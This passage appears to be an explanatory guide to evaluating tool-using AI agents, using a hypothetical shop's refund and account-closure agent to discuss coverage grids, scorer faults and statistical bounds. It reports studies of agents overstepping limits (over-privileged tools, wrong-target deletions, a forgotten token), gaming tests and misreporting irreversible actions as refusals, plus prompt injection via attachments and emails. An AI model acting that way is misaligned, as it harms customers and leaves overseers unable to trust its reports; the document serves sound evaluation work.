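A random sample can therefore miss closure requests, just as a replay of past conversations can. The shop would need about 3,000 scenarios for a 95% chance of including at least one. An agent that mishandled one in ten of these requests would harm about five customers a month.

### Two test sets, reported separately

The shop could write closure scenarios, but adding enough to be useful would make closure far more common in the test than in live use. It therefore needs both a representative test set, which keeps the proportions of live use, and a targeted set for closure and other rare cases.

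In the 1980s, software engineer John Musa and his colleagues developed the operational profile, which describes how often people use each function of a program. Testers who follow it focus on the most-used functions, so they find common failures quickly and measure reliability under realistic conditions. But they do little testing of rarely used functions, even those where a fault would be disastrous.

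StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* later allowed for this by recommending that effort be divided in proportion to "use and criticality". Closure is rarely used but highly critical. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) adds that anyone who describes a population before studying it must include the infrequent and exceptional cases.

The two sets need separate results. Suppose the shop adds 70 targeted scenarios and the agent passes 49 of them. Together with the 388 passes in the original 400, that makes 437 out of 470, or 93%. This figure doesn't estimate the pass rate in live use, because the targeted scenarios are much rarer there. It also hides the fact that the agent failed 30% of the targeted scenarios. (The original 400 aren't properly representative either, since staff wrote them from help pages.)

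The shop would need to know how often each difficulty arises in live conversations for weighting the targeted results by frequency to help. It can count closure requests, but it can't easily estimate how many customers will send a file containing a hidden instruction.

### Coverage measures

The shop's report doesn't break down its 400 scenarios, so the reader has to ask for the files. They show that a refund was due in 24 scenarios, the customer asked for a refund that wasn't due in 6, and no scenario concerned account closure. The agent has one tool for each of its eight permissions. Its tool coverage, the share of tools it called at least once during testing, is 7 out of 8, or 87.5%.

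Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a technical report on testing agents after each change, defines tool coverage and four related measures:

- Decision-path coverage compares the number of different sequences of actions and tool calls seen in testing with an estimate of how many are possible.
- State-space coverage rises with the number of distinct situations the agent reached, based on its place in the workflow, its stored data and the recent conversation.
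- Boundary coverage is the share of extreme input values that the tests tried or came close to, such as the smallest and largest refunds.
- Model coverage is the share of the language models the agent is meant to support that the testers tried.

Nobody can list every possible path, so Bhardwaj borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If the tests produced $d$ different paths, of which $f_1$ appeared once and $f_2$ appeared twice, the estimated total is

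$$d + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

Suppose the shop's runs followed 60 different paths, with 30 appearing once and 10 appearing twice. The estimated total is 60 + 900/20 = 105, which gives a path coverage of 57%. A large number of one-off paths suggests that many more remain unseen. But the estimate covers only paths that similar scenarios could produce, so if no simulated customer asks to close an account, it leaves out whatever the agent would do in response to that request.

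Tool coverage has a simpler weakness. As Bhardwaj notes, it counts one call with a trivial input as much as varied use. A single $5 refund on a straightforward order would be enough to cover the refund tool. Boundary coverage partly fixes this by requiring tests with very small and very large refunds. But both refunds might be due, in which case the agent would still have no reason to refuse one.

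Bhardwaj combines the five measures into one score, their geometric mean. If the shop tested closure once, its tool coverage would rise from 87.5% to 100%, but the combined score would rise by only 2.7% if the other measures stayed the same. The increase would be the same if the untested tool were the help-page search. Testers can weight the five measures differently, but the weights don't distinguish dangerous tools from harmless ones.

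Mutation testing, another of Bhardwaj's methods, is more useful here. Testers deliberately damage the agent and check whether the results change. The shop could delete the $500 refund limit from the prompt and run the 400 scenarios again. If the results changed no more than they normally do between runs, then either the agent wasn't relying on that instruction or no scenario gave it a reason to refund more than $500. Checking the order values in the scenarios would help show which.

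*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) applies mutation testing, a common technique for ordinary code, to the harness code of popular open-source agents. It also measures how much of that code the developers' own tests run. These measures can reveal untested code, but a test could run every line of a refund function without giving the agent a reason to refuse a refund.

### Counting opportunities

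"No wrongful refunds in 400 conversations" may provide fewer than 400 pieces of evidence. To find out how many it provides, a reader needs four counts for each permission. The table gives these counts for the shop's test.

| Number of runs in which... | Refunds | Account closures |
|---|---|---|
| the tool was available | 400 | 400, if the test credential allowed closure |
| a request gave the agent an opportunity to act | 30 | 0 |
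| the agent acted | Not stated | 0 |
| the agent acted wrongly | Not stated | 0 |

An opportunity is a point in a run at which the agent could have taken the action being tested. An agent can have a tool available and never get an opportunity to use it. For example, if the agent hands a customer to staff before finding the order, it never reaches the decision about whether to pay. The 30 in the table is therefore an upper limit until somebody reads the transcripts.

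Only six of the 30 refund requests could show whether the agent pays customers who ask for money they aren't due. In the other 24, it could still refund the wrong amount or the wrong order. The agent could also technically have issued an unrequested refund on any order it had open. The shop can count those cases separately, but they provide little evidence of restraint because the agent had no reason to pay.

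The third count matters because an agent that never pays refunds also never pays a wrongful one. The absence of wrongful refunds means more if the agent also paid the 24 customers who were due refunds.

Closure has a zero in the last row too, but only because the agent never had the chance to get it wrong.

### A grid of permissions and conditions

The number of opportunities doesn't show whether they were varied. For example, six customers who politely ask for a late refund all test the same thing. A grid of permissions against conditions shows which combinations the test misses. The grid here covers the shop's two highest-ranked permissions and gives an example and the number of test scenarios for each cell.

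| Condition | Issue refunds | Tested | Close an account and erase its data | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action due | A lamp arrived broken last week | 24 | The account holder asks, and nothing is outstanding | 0 |
| Requested but not due | The returns period ended three months ago | 6 | A customer's former partner asks | 0 |
| Not requested, but a tempting shortcut | A refund would quickly end a complaint about a late parcel | 0 | Erasing a duplicate account would fix a login problem | 0 |
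| Ambiguous target | "Refund my last order", when there were two that day | 0 | "Close my old account", when both are old | 0 |
| Instruction hidden in outside content | An attached receipt tells the agent to refund another order | 0 | A forwarded email tells it to erase someone else's account | 0 |
| Approval refused or absent | Staff refuse the refund, and the customer keeps asking | 0 | Nobody on staff answers | 0 |
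| Tool failure midway | The payment system times out after receiving the request | 0 | The erasure stops halfway through | 0 |

Only 2 of the 14 cells contain any scenarios, although tool coverage is 87.5%. A grid for all five consequential permissions would have 35 cells. The shop should mark any cell that describes something impossible and give the reason. The number of scenarios in each cell also matters, because one scenario is much weaker evidence than 24, and what a pass rate rules out depends on that number.

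Hsu and colleagues recommend a similar coverage record, which lists the conditions, actions, consequences and safeguards that the testers covered and those they missed. They also propose setting "floors", or minimum results the agent must reach even if its average is good. The shop might decide in advance that the agent fails the whole evaluation if it erases the wrong account even once, however many parcels it tracks correctly.

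Hidden instructions need their own row because an agent can't avoid reading outside content. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that attackers can leave instructions in an email inbox the agent has permission to read. An attacker who has no access to the refund tool can try to make the agent use it for them. A test with only honest customers and attachments free of hidden instructions can't show whether that would work.

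*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that ambiguous targets cause problems. It uses 69 families of tasks in software operations, such as deleting an old branch of a project or rolling back a release. It varies the wording of each instruction to change how clearly it states the intended action, how precisely it identifies the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one. This produces 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all. The files, tools and correct action stay the same, so any difference in behaviour comes from the wording.

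Across five combinations of agent and model, agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. They either changed the wrong thing or used a broader or more destructive command than they needed. Vague targets were the main reason agents changed the wrong thing. Signs that a mistake would affect a shared system barely discouraged them from acting.

Three-quarters of the prompts left the target unclear on purpose, so these rates are not an estimate for everyday use. The paper's abstract also gives the range as a share of "runs", but the introduction specifies "acted runs". If an agent acted in half of its runs and crossed a boundary in 60% of those, it would have crossed one in 30% of all runs. Still, the experiment shows how much a test can miss if every instruction names exactly one order or account.

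### Choosing more power than the task needs

Testers can easily overlook the rows for tempting shortcuts and tool failures because nobody in those scenarios asks for anything forbidden. The agent has an ordinary task and chooses a risky way to do it.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) tested this with 544 simulated scenarios. Each gave the agent a task and six tools, three with narrow access and three with broader access or greater power. To answer a question about a calendar, for example, an agent might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that can also read emails and files. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that every tool could do the job alone, so an agent never needed the more powerful ones.

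The narrow tools sometimes returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection. The agent had up to five turns and could retry, switch to another narrow tool or choose a more powerful one. Yang and colleagues counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a more powerful tool before it had tried every narrow tool.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and about 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models have replaced several of these, so the rates are now of limited use.

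GPT-5.2's results show why the tool errors matter. It chose a more powerful tool first in only 5 of the 544 scenarios (0.9%). It did so in another 13 after trying one narrow tool and in another 35 after trying two, for a total of 53 (9.7%). If every tool had worked the first time, the test would have missed those 48 later cases.

The shop's mock refund tool also works every time, and its mock order lookup may too. The agent needs only the order lookup to tell a customer where a parcel is. If the lookup timed out in live use, the agent could wait and try again, or it could open the full customer record, which contains much more personal data. To find out which it would do, the shop can make the mock lookup time out during testing.

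Yang and colleagues treat the agent's switch as premature because a third narrow tool is still untried, but a company could reasonably set a different threshold. After two connection errors, a user in a hurry might be happy for the agent to try whatever works. The scenarios are also artificial, since few real agents have six interchangeable tools for one job. A company should therefore decide which switches it considers acceptable, and test its own tools under failure, before drawing conclusions from these rates.

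Good results on refusing harmful requests don't show whether an agent avoids over-privileged tools. Yang and colleagues found that AgentAlign, a training method that teaches agents to refuse such requests, reduced one small Qwen model's score on a benchmark of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. For a small Mistral model, that rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Telling agents in the prompt to prefer narrow tools helped, but less once those tools started to fail.

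### What an agent says and what it does

Asking the agent what it would do provides only weak evidence for the empty cells. For example, the shop could describe a former partner who wants to close a customer's account and ask the agent whether closing it would be acceptable. The agent would probably answer correctly, but it might still close the account if it had a working closure tool.

An August 2025 study measured this gap directly. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, started with 328 simulated runs in which an agent had done something risky, and made three tests from each:

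1. The knowledge test described the situation in general terms and asked whether the action was risky. In one case, a user's disk was nearly full and the agent had deleted files without checking whether they mattered.
2. The identification test showed the model the detailed record of the run and asked the same question.
3. The execution test put the model into the run just before the risky action and let it choose what to do next.

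All nine models passed the knowledge test more than 98% of the time. They passed the identification test between 60.3% and 88.4% of the time, and the execution test only between 4.8% and 25.6% of the time.

These figures probably exaggerate the gap. Every case in the knowledge test was risky, so a model that called everything risky would get a perfect score. The execution test used situations where agents had already gone wrong, and a model passed only if another language model judged its next step completely safe. The models also date from 2023 to early 2025, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

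A more recent experiment suggests why the gap can persist. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models situations in which a tool call would work but the rules forbade it. Sometimes a model correctly judged that the system should block the call but still preferred to make it. The researchers then altered the models' internal activity to push their judgments towards "block". This reliably changed the judgments, but it affected the choice of action only 1.0% to 3.6% as much as an equally strong alteration aimed at the action itself.

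Chen, Zhao and colleagues measured the models' preferences from the probabilities they assigned to each possible tool call, and did not have them carry out whole tasks. All three models are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that better answers about safety will lead to safer actions.

Agents can also misreport an action after taking it. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, found agents that took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. A cell in the grid should therefore count as tested only if the agent had a working tool and the testers recorded what the agent did with it.

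### Testing a limit that software enforces

For some of these risks, the shop can test a limit instead of the agent's behaviour. To test whether the agent obeys the $500 limit in its prompt, the shop needs scenarios with expensive orders and persistent customers. It must run each scenario several times, because the agent may comply nine times and give in on the tenth. The result is a compliance rate, which may change with the next model version and may be too high if the agent recognises that it is in a test.

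If the shop put the cap on the payment credential instead, it could test the cap as ordinary software. A tester would use the credential to request a refund of $500.01 without involving the agent. The payment system should refuse every time, and if it pays even once, the cap doesn't work.

This kind of test suits any control that checks each request when the agent makes it, a principle security engineers call "complete mediation". Surapani and colleagues apply it to agents and argue that checking each tool call is safer than giving the agent a broad credential at the start. They don't treat the planning model as trustworthy in itself, so its proposed actions must pass a check outside the model.

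One refused request isn't enough, though. The shop should also try:

- a refund of exactly $500, which the system should allow;
- two refunds of $300 on the same order, which may reveal that nobody decided whether the cap applies to each payment or each order;
- two requests at the same moment;
- a refund by any other route the agent has, such as a browser logged in to the payment website.

Passing all of these tests is good evidence but not proof, because the agent may have a route that nobody thought of. For example, it could still find a forgotten token, as the agent at PocketOS did.

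An enforced cap also doesn't prevent wrongful refunds below $500. Whether a customer is due $40 for a broken lamp depends on the facts of the case, so the shop still has to test the agent's judgment on refunds below the cap. But the cap makes this testing more manageable, because the behaviour tests no longer have to show that the agent will never pay out $3,000 by mistake.

When a limit blocks the agent during a test, the shop should record both the attempt and the block, as Hsu and colleagues recommend. If the agent tried to refund $3,000 and the payment system blocked it, the limit worked but the agent made a serious mistake. The number of attempts indicates how much the shop depends on that limit.

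### Testing destructive actions safely

Even permissions that a company considers too dangerous to test should be tested, but away from live systems. For example, no shop should let an agent erase real customers' accounts to see whether it picks the right ones.

Ji and colleagues tested agents on destructive commands without putting any real system at risk. Each run took place in an isolated container with restricted network access, and the agent could act without asking for confirmation. The runs used real versions of lightweight tools and imitations of those too large to install, which accepted the same commands as the real tools and returned the same kinds of output and errors. A script rebuilt the starting conditions before every run, and a program compared the files and services before and after the run.

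The shop has several ways to do something similar:

- **A replica.** The shop fills a copy of its customer database with invented people and lets the agent close accounts there. The copy should include duplicate accounts and shared names, since a mistake is most likely with those.
- **A dry run.** The closure tool records which account it would have erased but leaves the data alone. The agent should get the same reply as in live use, because a message such as "dry run successful" would reveal the test.
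- **A restorable copy.** The shop saves the state of a test system, lets the agent make real changes to it and then restores it. This also shows whether the restoration works, which the shop should know before it relies on a backup.

All three depend on keeping the test separate from the live shop. Before the first run, somebody should confirm that the test environment contains no live credentials and can't reach the live database or send real email.

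A replica can't reproduce everything. Testing in one may show that the agent chooses the right account, but not whether the live closure tool also removes that customer's data from an outside mailing service. The shop can check this without the agent by creating an account for an invented customer in the live system and closing it by hand.

If the shop still can't test a permission properly, it can take that permission away from the agent. Staff could easily handle all of the erasures, since there are only about ten a month. The agent could still collect the customer's request and check for open orders before passing the request to staff.

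### How much coverage is enough

No rule specifies how many cells a company must fill. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, August 2026) reported that there is no widely accepted standard for deciding when an agent has been tested enough. Practitioners use their own judgment, for instance by covering unusual cases, grouping similar requests, sampling past runs or setting an acceptable failure rate. Two companies can therefore both call their tests thorough and mean very different things.

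Many projects probably leave some parts of the grid empty. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7% to 8% of tests covered requirements such as security, privacy, performance or recovery from failures, and most of those tests were about security. They add that software for building agents rarely lets testers make tools fail on purpose, which may be why few tests cover failures midway through a task.

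The shop would do better to set a requirement for each permission before testing starts than to rely on the percentage of cells filled. It could fill 28 of its 35 cells, or 80%, and still leave out everything to do with account closure. The requirements might be several scenarios in every possible cell for refunds and closures, fewer for email, address changes and customer records, and only routine tests for searching help pages. Someone who thinks a wrong delivery address is more serious than the shop assumes can then object to the requirement for address changes.

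## Checking what the scorer observed

Testing every combination of permissions and conditions achieves little if the scorer misjudges the runs. The shop reported that 388 of its 400 runs passed, but not how they were scored. The scorer might have compared database records, searched the agent's messages for certain words, or asked a language model whether the agent had helped the customer. These methods use different evidence, so they can give different results for the same run.

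### One refund, five kinds of evidence

Palia and colleagues separate five kinds of evidence about an action: the agent's statement, its request to a tool, the tool's response, the change in the system's state, and the judgement that the change was authorised.

Suppose the shop runs a refund scenario on a copy of its payment system instead of the mock. A customer wants a refund for a $40 lamp, but none is due because the returns period ended three months ago. The agent requests the refund anyway. The connection drops just after the payment system receives the request, so the harness sends it again without telling the agent.

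| Evidence | What the testers find | What it proves | Result if the scorer checks only this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's statement | "I've refunded $40 to your card" | The agent told the customer this | Pass |
| Tool request | One request for $40 on the lamp order | The agent asked for this refund | Pass |
| Tool's response | "Refund accepted" | The tool gave this reply | Pass |
| Changed state | Two payments of $40 in the ledger | The shop paid out $80 | Fail |
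| Judgement on authorisation | The returns period was over, and staff had made no exception | The agent had no grounds to pay anything | Fail |

The harness caused the double payment, which the shop could prevent by making the payment system ignore repeats of the same request. The agent made the decision to pay, which would have been wrong even if the money had gone out only once.

The ledger alone doesn't show whether a refund was authorised. The scorer also needs the customer's identity and request, the agent's permissions and the shop's policy. Testers usually account for these by recording the correct outcome of each scenario in advance, as τ-bench does with its expected database. A match then shows that the change happened and that the policy allowed it, provided the testers applied the policy correctly.

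The shop's original test used a mock that moved no money. Unless the mock recorded payments, the scorer had no changed state to inspect, and Palia and colleagues would limit the conclusion to what the agent said and the tool calls it made. The shop could then claim that its agent requested the right refunds, but not that customers received them.

Other permissions need different checks. For an email, the scorer should check the text, the recipient and whether the message was delivered. For an account closure, it should confirm that the right customer's data is gone and that everyone else's is still there. Reading a customer record leaves the database unchanged, so comparing databases can't reveal a privacy breach, and the scorer has to search the agent's messages for someone else's details.

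### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Even widely used benchmarks have faulty scorers. In July 2025 Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which they based on 17 agent benchmarks, earlier reports of flaws and their own experience of building benchmarks. It separates two requirements:

- Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if, and only if, it has the ability that the task is meant to measure.
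- Outcome validity means that a positive score shows that the agent really completed the task.

A shop scenario would lack task validity if a note in the order record revealed the correct decision, because the agent could pass without understanding the returns policy. It would lack outcome validity if the scorer passed every run in which the agent wrote "refunded".

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. The table lists some of the errors the researchers measured.

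| Benchmark | Flaw | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | The agent could alter the tests | An agent could score 100% without solving anything |
| τ-bench (airline tasks) | Doing nothing counted as success on some tasks | An agent that did nothing scored 38% |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests varied their inputs too little | Correctness about 31 percentage points too high |
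| WebArena (tasks on websites) | Loose text matching and an unreliable judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (tasks in the Chrome browser) | Live websites had changed since the benchmark's release | 28 points too low for one agent |

The τ-bench flaw comes from tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should check the booking and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. But the scorer required only an unchanged database on these tasks, so an agent that returned an empty response also passed. Such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent running GPT-4o, but only 6% of the retail tasks.

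Zhu and colleagues treat this as a failure of both kinds of validity. The agent can pass without knowing the ticket rules, and the scorer can't distinguish a correct refusal from no response.

They corrected one benchmark, CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in web applications. Its scorer counted one type of attack as successful if a particular command appeared in a log, even if the command had never run. This overstated performance by 32.5 percentage points. Another fix closed an unintended route to a server and lowered success rates by 10%.

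τ-bench now has successors, but a higher version number doesn't prove that scores and actions always agree. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, cites an audit of 300 completed retail runs on τ³-bench, in which the score disagreed with the recorded actions in 24. The disagreement alone doesn't show how many of those agents should have passed.

A simple precaution is to run an agent that does nothing and publish its score. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, included results for any trivial system. The shop could run this check in an afternoon, and any scenario the do-nothing agent passed would need a stricter scoring rule.

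### Safe because it did nothing

An agent that does nothing also gets a perfect score on a safety test that counts only harmful actions. The table shows how three imaginary agents would score on the shop's 30 refund scenarios.

| Agent | Due refunds paid (of 24) | Refunds correctly withheld (of 6) | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 6 | 20% |
| Pays everyone who asks | 24 | 0 | 80% |
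| Is too cautious | 18 | 6 | 80% |

The agent that pays everyone and the overly cautious agent have the same pass rate, although only the first makes wrongful refunds. The number of wrongful refunds doesn't separate useful agents from useless ones either, because the silent agent and the cautious agent both make none. Readers need task success and safety results side by side, from the same runs. The clearest report would give separate counts of runs in which the agent completed the task safely, completed it but caused harm, left it undone without harm, or left it undone and caused harm.

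An agent can cause harm by doing nothing. If a customer reports that a stranger has changed the delivery address on an order and the agent never replies, the parcel goes to the stranger. But a database comparison would show no wrongful action by the agent.

When a scenario calls for a refusal, an agent that does nothing should not pass. The shop could require the agent to look up the order, decline the refund and give the correct reason. Scoring this is harder than checking that the ledger is unchanged, but it tests whether the agent applied the policy.

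### When the harness reads the wrong state

Inspecting the final state doesn't help if the scorer reads it at the wrong time. Chen's October 2026 study audited 4,320 runs on τ-bench's retail tasks and found this fault.

τ-bench's scoring function works out the correct ending of a task by resetting the database and carrying out the reference solution in it, then leaves the database in that state. This is harmless in the benchmark's own software, which has already recorded what the agent did and doesn't read the database again. But Chen's harness scored each run separately after it had ended. By then the database held the correct solution, so almost every agent appeared to have produced it. Even an agent that changed nothing and said goodbye could pass the database check.

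Chen replayed the agents' recorded tool calls on a clean database because Chen couldn't reproduce the original runs. The model provider offered neither fixed model versions nor a way to make a model repeat its behaviour exactly. All 33,402 tool results matched the originals character for character, which is strong evidence that the replay was faithful. The number of runs that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883. The overall success rate, which also depends on what the agent told the customer, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

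The error also distorted the comparison between agents. Correcting it lowered success rates by 24.0 to 33.6 percentage points, depending on the agent, and moved DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from first place to third out of four. A fault in the scorer can favour some agents more than others, so using the same scorer for every agent isn't enough to make a comparison fair. Even the corrected results don't establish a winner, because the difference between the top two agents was too small to be statistically reliable.

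Two easy checks would have caught the fault. One is to score a finished run twice and see whether the result or the database changes. The other is to confirm, before scoring, that the database still holds what the agent left there.

Chen built eight such checks and tested them by planting faults in scorers. The checks detected 54 of the 57 planted faults that measurably changed a scorer's behaviour. On all three sets of tasks, they missed a scorer that hid its own errors. Chen also designed the faults, so this result isn't an estimate of how many unknown faults the checks would find. The method couldn't be transferred to a second benchmark.

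The study also measured how much results depend on the test's configuration. One agent sometimes stalled, sending at least five nearly empty replies in a row without calling a tool. It stalled in 9.81% of retail runs when its policy, tool descriptions and error messages were in English, but in 1.76% when all three were in Chinese. Its success rate was 5.6 points higher in Chinese.

The simulated customer's language also affected stalling, but not in a consistent direction. When the customer wrote in Chinese instead of English, stalling rose from 6.48% to 13.15% on the retail tasks and fell from 9.67% to 4.33% on the airline tasks. Only one agent stalled often enough to show these effects. The English and Chinese versions of its documents were tested at different times, so the provider may have changed the model in between. The results don't show that either language is better for agents.

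Stalling can also inflate safety scores, because a stalled agent takes no further action and may therefore pass a scenario whose correct ending is an unchanged database. Testers should count stalled runs separately, not as careful refusals.

### When the agent can reach the answers

An agent can also pass without doing the intended work if the test offers a shortcut. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) examines 15 benchmarks for shortcuts. It checks whether a shortcut was available, whether the agent used it, and whether the scorer gave credit for the result. The score is misleading if the agent received credit for using the shortcut. It can also be misleading without one, if the scorer gives credit for invalid work.

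One of the benchmarks was AutoLab, which has 36 long research and engineering tasks. Shao and colleagues found that 24 of them were exposed, meaning that the test made a shortcut available:

- In 11 tasks, the weakness was in the evaluation pipeline, the process that turns the agent's work into a score. For example, a speed test might repeat the same input, so that a program could store its answer instead of working it out again.
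- In 8, the agent could reach hidden state, which is information meant only for the scorer, such as the correct answers, or details that it was supposed to work out for itself.
- In 4, the answer or a near-complete solution was public.
- In 1, the test data followed a predictable pattern.

The evaluation pipeline and hidden state therefore account for 19 of the 24 exposed tasks. Both are faults in how the developers built the test and could affect any agent that takes it.

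A shortcut in the test doesn't prove that the agent took it. In one task, the agent had access to the expected results but ignored them and wrote a genuine solution. In another, the agent was supposed to search for an efficient design, but it reproduced a published one and received full marks. The paper's abstract refers to "evidence of exposures and reward hacking" in 66.7% of AutoLab tasks, but the detailed audit supports only the claim that 66.7% contained a shortcut.

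Shao and colleagues also found a more recent case of an empty response receiving credit. In WildClawBench, another agent benchmark, an agent asked to summarise a book chapter read it and stopped without writing anything. The benchmark's check marked the submission invalid, but the scorer gave it full marks.

The shop could make a similar mistake by storing the expected decision for each scenario in the simulated customer's record, where the agent's lookup tool can read it. The scorer should read these decisions from a separate system that the agent can't reach.

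Testers who know that a model has cheated still have to decide how to score the run. In June 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. METR didn't regard any of the three estimates as robust.

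No scoring rule is ideal for runs in which the model cheated. Counting them as passes credits it with work it didn't do. Counting them as failures may understate its ability, because it might have succeeded honestly. Leaving them out changes the mix of tasks, since a model may cheat more on some than on others. A report should state which rule it used and how the result changes under the alternatives. The number of runs in which the agent cheated also matters in itself to a company deciding whether to trust it with refunds.

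### Inspecting the scorer

With access to the run records, a reader can find many of these faults without rerunning the test:

- Read some passing runs. Testers tend to read the failures, but a scorer's false passes are among the successes. If one pass in ten is wrong, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one. Very short runs deserve extra attention, as do agents that pass the hard tasks and fail the easy ones, a pattern that Zhu and colleagues regard as a possible sign of a shortcut.
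- Find the state that the scorer inspected. The testers should be able to name the ledger, table or file, and say when the scorer read it and whether the agent could have changed it by an unintended route. If the scorer read only the transcript, the result covers what the agent said and the tool calls it made.
- Look for side effects outside the task. τ-bench compares the whole database, but OSWorld checks only the parts relevant to each task, so an agent could do extra damage and still pass. In the shop, the scorer should fail a run in which the agent pays the right refund but also changes the customer's delivery address. It should check sent emails as well, because they may leave no trace in the database.
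- If a language model acted as judge, ask how the testers validated it. They should have compared its verdicts with people's on similar runs, checked that it gives the same verdict when it sees the same run again, and tested whether an agent can talk it into a pass.

Judges can miss simple errors. In one WebArena task, the correct journey time was 63 minutes, but the judge accepted an answer that gave two stages of 45 and 8 minutes, which add up to 53.

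A judge can agree with human reviewers on most runs and still miss every failure. If 97% of the shop's runs were genuine passes, a judge that approved every run would agree with the reviewers 97% of the time. The report should therefore give the share of known failures the judge caught and the number of good runs it wrongly rejected.

Shao and colleagues published figures of this kind for the model they used to detect shortcuts. On 53 runs that people had also labelled, it identified 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied its answer from a source, and it wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 in which the agent had worked the answer out. Most of its flags were correct, but it missed 9 copied answers. If the shop's judge missed wrongful refunds at the same rate, it would overlook about one in four.

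A program can read the ledger to find out how much money moved, so the shop doesn't need a judge for that. The shop could reserve the judge for questions a program can't easily answer, such as whether the agent explained a refusal clearly, and have staff read every run in which the agent paid a refund that wasn't due.

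## Calculating what a pass rate can rule out

Even if the shop's scorer judges all 400 runs correctly, the 97% pass rate can hide the failures that matter most. In six of the scenarios, a customer asked for a refund that wasn't due, and the agent passed all six. If it had refunded all six customers, it would have passed 382 runs instead of 388, and its score would have fallen only from 97% to 95.5%. An agent that refunded all six but made no other mistakes would score 98.5%, higher than the shop's agent did.

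Reported separately, the agent's score on these six runs is 100%, but six runs can't rule out much.

### What a result without failures rules out

Suppose the agent wrongly pays a fraction $p$ of the customers who ask for a refund they aren't owed. If the runs are independent, the chance that it handles $n$ of these requests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. An agent with a 50% failure rate would pass all six runs only 1.6% of the time, so the shop's result is good evidence against a rate that high. An agent with a 10% failure rate would pass all six 53% of the time, so the result is no reason to dismiss that rate.

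By convention, statisticians often draw the line at 5%. They look for the failure rate at which a clean result would have exactly a 5% chance, and treat anything higher as ruled out:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$, so the bound is roughly $3/n$. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of treatments, recommends it for trials with more than 30 participants in which nobody had the side effect.

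The table assumes that the live shop receives 1,000 undue refund requests a month.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound | Approximation, 3/n | Wrongful refunds a month at the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 50% | 393 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 95 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 10 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |

The last column is an upper bound, not a forecast. An agent that passed six runs might never pay a wrongful refund, but six runs aren't enough to distinguish it from one that pays hundreds a month. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. That doesn't mean the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

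A company that wants more certainty can replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.01, which raises the bound for 300 clean runs from 1.0% to 1.5%. A single failure in 300 runs also raises the 95% bound, to about 1.6%.

The number $n$ must count opportunities, not all the runs in the test. If the shop used all 400 runs to calculate the bound for undue refund requests, it would get 0.75%, or about 7 wrongful refunds a month instead of 393.

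Bhardwaj suggests reporting such results as pass, fail or inconclusive. If the shop will accept refunds on at most 1% of ineligible requests, six clean runs are inconclusive, but about 300 would be enough for a pass.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to tests that try to make models produce harmful answers. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 clean trials, meaning trials with no harmful answer, and AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to provide them. But 520 clean trials barely help to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because that result is 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. Kaur, who works in a security company's research lab, audited eight test suites and concludes that they are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

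### When the assumptions fail

The bound depends on the runs being independent, the scenarios being a random sample of the requests the agent will meet in deployment, and the scoring being correct. The tested agent must also be the same version as the deployed one and behave as it would in live use.

Scoring errors are the easiest to correct for if their size is known. If the scorer misses a quarter of wrongful refunds, 300 apparently clean runs give an upper bound on the wrongful refund rate of about 1.3% instead of 1.0%.

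The sampling assumption fails for the shop because staff wrote its six scenarios from the help pages. The 39% bound would be valid only for requests like those in the test, not, for example, for requests from customers who lie about what arrived.

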